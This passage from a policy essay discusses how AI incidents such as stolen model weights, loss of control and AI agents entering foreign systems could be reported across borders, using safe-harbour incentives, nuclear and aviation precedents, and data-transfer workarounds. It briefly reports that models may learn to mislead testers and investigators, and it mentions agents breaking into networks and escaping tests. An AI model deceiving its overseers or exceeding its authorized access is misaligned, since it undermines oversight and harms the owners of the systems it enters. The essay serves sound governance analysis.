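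The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) records ideas from a closed session with 36 experts from 12 countries at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and law held in London in December 2025. One resulting recommendation would void non-disclosure agreements that companies use to stop staff from reporting AI hazards to "competent authorities". For cross-border warnings, the law would also have to specify whether a foreign regulator counts as a competent authority.

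Some incidents are hard for anyone to see. Anyone can run an open-weight model, whose weights are public, on their own computers, where its developer can't monitor it. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, conclude that reporting should cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that use such models. They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. Patients may also lie to doctors about their symptoms, but a lab testing a sample for a virus doesn't face this problem.

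The largest gap is that no one has the WHO's power to act on a rumour. The OECD already runs a monitor that searches the press for AI incidents, a rough counterpart to the GPHIN system that picked up early signs of SARS. But no international body can require a government or developer to respond to a rumour within 24 hours and warn other countries if the response is unsatisfactory. Journalists partly fill this gap, as when *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google about Gemini, but they can't require an answer.

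### What could a company get for reporting?

A frontier developer may want information that it can't collect itself, such as who stole its model or whether the same attackers are inside its competitors' networks, but it doesn't need a cheap vaccine or a team of foreign doctors. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked better sharing of incidents and threat intelligence second in importance among possible security measures and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The resulting agenda also includes government sharing of classified threat intelligence with laboratories.

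A government could give this intelligence only to developers that report their own incidents, much as the international vaccine group supplied meningitis vaccine only to countries that documented an epidemic. But a country without an epidemic didn't need the vaccine, while a developer with nothing to report still needs to know about attackers, so it would make more sense to share the intelligence with every developer that agrees to report and cut off any that hides an incident. Even then, a government might hesitate to cut off a company if millions of people depended on its products being secure.

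*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, proposes a financial version of the same idea. Developers would pay a sum before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in instalments for participating in good faith. The sum would have to be very large to influence a company that spends billions on computing.

A non-profit's survey of companies' safety practices (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes an existing agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. According to the survey, details of how they use the agreement are unclear, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever sped up a warning.

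*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting may be more effective for risks that the reporters have a shared interest in stopping, or when it comes with a safe harbour or another reward. Theft of model weights is a shared risk because any developer could be the next target, while an embarrassing accident in one company's tests is much less of one. The report also suggests letting agencies pass anonymized findings to other developers. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, lists access to such findings among possible rewards for reporting.

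Aid could also go to the people who receive a warning. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for putting advanced AI into the hands of cyber defenders. If developers offered this to foreign utilities and government agencies, the recipients could act on warnings sooner, and they would have a reason to tell developers about suspicious agents. (It would also be good marketing for OpenAI, which sells the tools.)

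Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, asks what OpenAI owed the Australian officials who had to deal with its agent. Making companies pay for the cleanup would be fair, but it could discourage reporting if only those that came forward ended up paying. The law would have to charge them the same amount however the incident came to light, and preferably more if they had hidden it.

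### Lawsuits, investigations and market bans

For a developer, the reporting penalty is mostly legal. California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The subpoena came a day after reports that a federal consumer-protection inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. California had opened its investigation after the Hugging Face hack. The attorney general had good reason to investigate, but a developer that had hidden a similar hack would have avoided the questions, at least for a while.

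Criminal charges are a smaller risk because the main American law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Fischer and Presta point out that when an AI agent acts by itself, no person is clearly responsible.

Private lawsuits are probably a greater worry. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, draws on eight years of running the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar lawsuits pending. McGregor argues that companies now avoid writing down AI harms because a court could make them hand the records to plaintiffs. Many instead collect bug reports and user complaints without calling any of them incidents.

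*Architecting Candor*, which McGregor also co-wrote, argues that the risk of litigation leads companies to produce too few formal analyses of what went wrong, which leaves their own boards short of information (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor*, 2026). If so, that risk also makes incidents harder to detect, much as a government that doesn't want to report an outbreak has less reason to look for one.

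This argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure how many analyses companies failed to write. The nearest figure is from a survey cited by Wei and Heim, in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from disclosure in court. People don't always do what they say they would in a survey, and a doctor is in a different position from a company with a legal department.

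Market bans are the closest equivalent to travel bans. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, shortly after OpenAI disclosed a leak of users' data. The authority mentioned the leak, but its main complaints were about the use of personal data for training and the lack of age checks. A developer's home government could also restrict exports of a model after learning that the model had helped an attacker. Neither response is routine yet, but a company can't assume that either will stay rare.

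The penalty for reporting an incident would probably be heaviest between rival countries. Ge's model of outbreak reporting predicts that powerful states impose the harshest bans on countries with which they have weak ties. By the same logic, a Chinese developer that admitted its agent had entered an American hospital's network could lose the entire American market, whereas OpenAI had to apologize to a parliamentary inquiry in Australia.

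### Would safe harbour protect negligence?

To address these penalties, GovAI proposes piloting safe harbour, which means reducing a company's legal exposure if it reports early and candidly. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

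Critics worry that safe harbour would let careless companies escape the consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wants liability for severe harms as a backstop, without a blanket safe harbour. Liability also gives a company a financial reason to warn the victim quickly when the damage it must pay for grows every day.

The reporting model helps to show when the critics are right. Suppose a company faces a penalty C of 100 if it reports an incident, and gains only 5 in aid (B) and 5 from early control (S). If it hides the incident and someone exposes it, it pays C plus an extra 30 for the cover-up (D). Safe harbour takes an amount H off the penalty, but only for companies that report. Reporting then pays if the chance of exposure satisfies:

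p > (C − H − B − S) / (C + D)

A general cut in penalties would lower C for everyone, so H would also be subtracted from the denominator. The table compares the two for an H of 40.

| Rule | Chance of exposure above which reporting pays | Company that expects a 40% chance | Company that expects an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 90/130 = 0.69 | Hides, expects to lose 52 | Reports, loses 90 |
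| Safe harbour for those who report | 50/130 = 0.38 | Reports, loses 50 | Reports, loses 50 |
| Same cut for everyone | 50/90 = 0.56 | Hides, expects to lose 36 | Reports, loses 50 |

Safe harbour leads the company with a 40% chance of exposure to report, but its expected loss falls only from 52 to 50, so it has almost as much reason to prevent incidents as before. The company with an 80% chance would have reported anyway, and its loss falls from 90 to 50, so it has less reason to be careful. The critics' objection is therefore strongest for incidents that would have come out anyway. A general cut in penalties is worse, because the first company would still hide incidents and would have less reason to prevent them.

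So protection should go to companies that report before anyone else has found the incident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a company gets reduced penalties or immunity if it discovers a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. It excludes certain serious or bad-faith cases. Excluding bad faith is sensible, but excluding serious cases would remove the incentive where a warning matters most. A better rule would stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but leave the company liable for the harm. Victims would still have to prove their case from other records, which could be difficult when the developer holds most of them.

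Aviation has the best-known example of such protection. Pilots and other American aviation workers can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by NASA because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim. NASA also runs a railway system modeled on it, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

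Wei and Heim doubt that the AI industry would follow aviation's example. Developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, but the AI industry has almost none. A pilot can report privately and keep flying, but a developer with an unusual model may be easy to identify even if NASA removes its name.

International air accident rules may be a better precedent for cross-border cases. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where a plane crashes must notify the countries where the plane was registered, operated, designed and built. Those countries can take part in an investigation whose only purpose is to prevent more accidents, while courts decide blame separately. An AI version would let the developer's government join the victim's investigation without admitting fault. It would not help with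 incidents that only the developer knows about, a problem that rarely arises with plane crashes.

### A short list of events that always need a warning

Safe harbour rewards companies for reporting, but they also need to know what to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that none of the regulations it compares defines the general term "incident". The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines, but none covers an event like the takeover of the German wiki (Constantin, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, 2026). California officials said the Hugging Face hack fell below their state's threshold.

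Companies take advantage of gaps like these. Wei and Heim cite research on American states that exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. When American rules on reporting car defects were vague, manufacturers denied that problems were safety-related, and one later recalled cars for a problem it had said was unrelated to safety.

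A short list would leave less room for argument, just as the International Health Regulations always require notice of smallpox and three other diseases. Three entries could come from the criteria that Gomez and colleagues would escalate before anyone is hurt. The fourth would cover events like the Medicare breach:

- theft of a frontier model's weights
- a developer's loss of control over a model
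- help from a model towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- an AI agent's unauthorized entry into a non-public system in another country

The list would have to apply during training, testing and internal use, as GovAI recommends, because that is when the 2026 break-ins happened. It would also have to specify who receives the reports. Reports of an intrusion could go to the owner of the system and a contact point in its government, while reports of stolen weights might need to go to every participating government.

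The fourth entry could produce too many reports, since developers run billions of tests and an agent might get past weak passwords on many trivial websites. A developer could group minor cases into a weekly notice, provided it still told each website's owner about the flaw. Missing a serious case among hundreds of minor ones would be worse than having a slightly incomplete list.

Deadlines can be short if the first report can be incomplete. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty for severe incidents, in which the company sends an early notice and adds to it as it investigates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest, and regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses. A phased duty would have removed OpenAI's reason for delaying its warning to Australia.

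The Athens participants saw problems with both voluntary and compulsory reporting. The Future Society notes that purely voluntary systems risk missing serious harms, while purely mandatory ones can produce poor reports that companies file only to comply. It recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. Voluntary reporting is sensible for most near misses, but theft of model weights and loss of control can also count as near misses, and they are too dangerous for reporting to be left to a company's discretion.

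### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power already has a treaty of roughly this kind. Governments adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* five months after the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union had acknowledged only after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. The treaty has 136 parties, according to OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

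The two-stage duty in the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident would suit AI well. A state must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, what happened, when and where. It must then "promptly" supply the details they need to limit the damage, such as the likely cause and the wind direction. It can mark those details as confidential. Every party must name a contact point that is always available, and the agency keeps the list up to date.

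The treaty still depends on a government's honesty. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* combines 1,100 measurements of the air and 200 of material that had settled on the ground. It concludes that a sizeable undeclared accident must have caused the release, and that the evidence points to a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly the Mayak complex. Russia denied having had an accident.

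Russia might also have had a legal excuse. The treaty applies only to releases that could matter for radiological safety in another state, and AFP's *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017) reported a French assessment that the levels in Europe were no danger to public health. An AI treaty that covered only incidents "significant" to other countries would give governments a similar excuse, which is another argument for naming specific events. AI would also have no equivalent of the monitoring stations, which can detect radiation from across a border even if no government reports it, because a stolen model gives off nothing that a neighbour can measure.

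### How could a report get past localization laws?

The simplest method is to leave out whatever the laws restrict. An alert about the Medicare breach could have read: "An AI agent run by our company entered your statistics website without permission on 18 June. Please restrict access to the site and call this number." This message contains no personal data, trade secrets or instructions for an attacker. If developers and governments agreed on such a form in advance, a lawyer would only have to check that nobody had added anything to it. The form would be less useful for reporting a planned biological attack, because the police would also need the suspect's name.

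Contact points are almost as cheap. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then passes each to the right agency. A country needs a similar office for AI alerts, with someone on duty at night who can tell a break-in from an ordinary bug report. The office should also be able to forward details without a second ministry's permission. Singapore's proposed pilot would be a good place to test such an office, and the US–China channel needs one at each end.

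Some records need official approval before they can leave the country, so governments should grant it before there is an emergency. Chinese developers can already have some transfers assessed in advance. Chinese authorities could also give standing approval for sending a fixed type of report to named foreign police offices, which would remove much of the uncertainty about Article 36. The European Commission could negotiate confidentiality arrangements with countries such as Brazil now. However, advance approvals can't cover every possible recipient, and the victim who most needs the warning may be one that nobody expected.

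An emergency exception would let companies send data to recipients they had not anticipated. Russia's data law already has one for transfers that protect people's lives or health. China could extend its exemption from transfer assessments to Article 36, and the United States could let companies disclose life-threatening conversations to foreign authorities as well as American ones. Governments that fear abuse could require companies to notify them within a day of sending the data, instead of asking for permission first. Legislatures may take years to pass such exceptions, so a standard form and a list of contact points should come first.

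It may be better to send investigators' questions across borders than to send the underlying records. Suppose Brazilian investigators want to know whether the people who attacked Polish pumps also asked a model about Brazilian ones. They could send that question to the developer, whose local staff would search the conversations and send back only a yes or no, with dates.

This works only if the records still exist, which is why GovAI wants rules on what data developers must preserve. Investigators would also have to trust the answer, and they could miss a pattern they didn't think to ask about. An independent auditor in the country could check the search. Even a yes-or-no answer sent from China to a foreign police force might need approval under Article 36.

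The Future Society recommends secure channels for incidents that affect several countries, and national systems that can exchange reports even if their rules differ. This is more realistic than waiting for countries to harmonize their data laws, because they can adopt a common form and a shared list of contacts without agreeing about privacy.

### Why a state might want to see reports first

A government may have good reasons to check a report before it goes abroad. Suppose a developer finds a prompt that makes a popular model write working malware, and needs ten days to fix the problem. If the developer sends the prompt to twenty governments, an intelligence service in any of them could start using it the same day. The developer understands its model better than its own government does, but the government probably knows much more about the recipients' hackers.

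A state may also know things that the company doesn't. The suspicious account might belong to an undercover police officer, or a warning might alert a spy that someone is watching. A company that wrongly blames another country's military for an attack could cause a diplomatic crisis. A government also has a duty to protect its residents' private conversations from foreign police who might use them to pursue dissidents.

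These are strong reasons to review technical detail and underlying records, but they rarely justify holding back an alert. Telling a hospital that an AI agent has been inside its network gives other attackers very little help. A developer can share the details the way software flaws are usually disclosed, first with whoever can fix the problem and then with others once a fix is ready.

A government that reviews an AI incident report could exploit the information in it while the foreign victim waits. Critics of China's vulnerability rules fear that intelligence agencies will use the flaws companies report, and the United States has a formal process for deciding which software flaws its agencies may keep secret for their own use. A fixed deadline would limit this risk. For example, the developer could send the report if the government hadn't objected within 24 hours.

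It would also help if the body receiving the reports were separate from the police and intelligence services, as NASA is in aviation. National AI safety institutes are plausible candidates, because they have technical staff and generally no power to punish companies. But foreign governments may not trust an institute, especially one that works closely with security agencies.

McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, since they have long experience of sharing information about software flaws and companies object less. This is good advice within one country or among allies, but a rival could use security details in an attack more easily than any other part of a report. The United States and China might find it easier to begin with accidents, such as an agent escaping from a test, which each side can describe without explaining how to repeat them.
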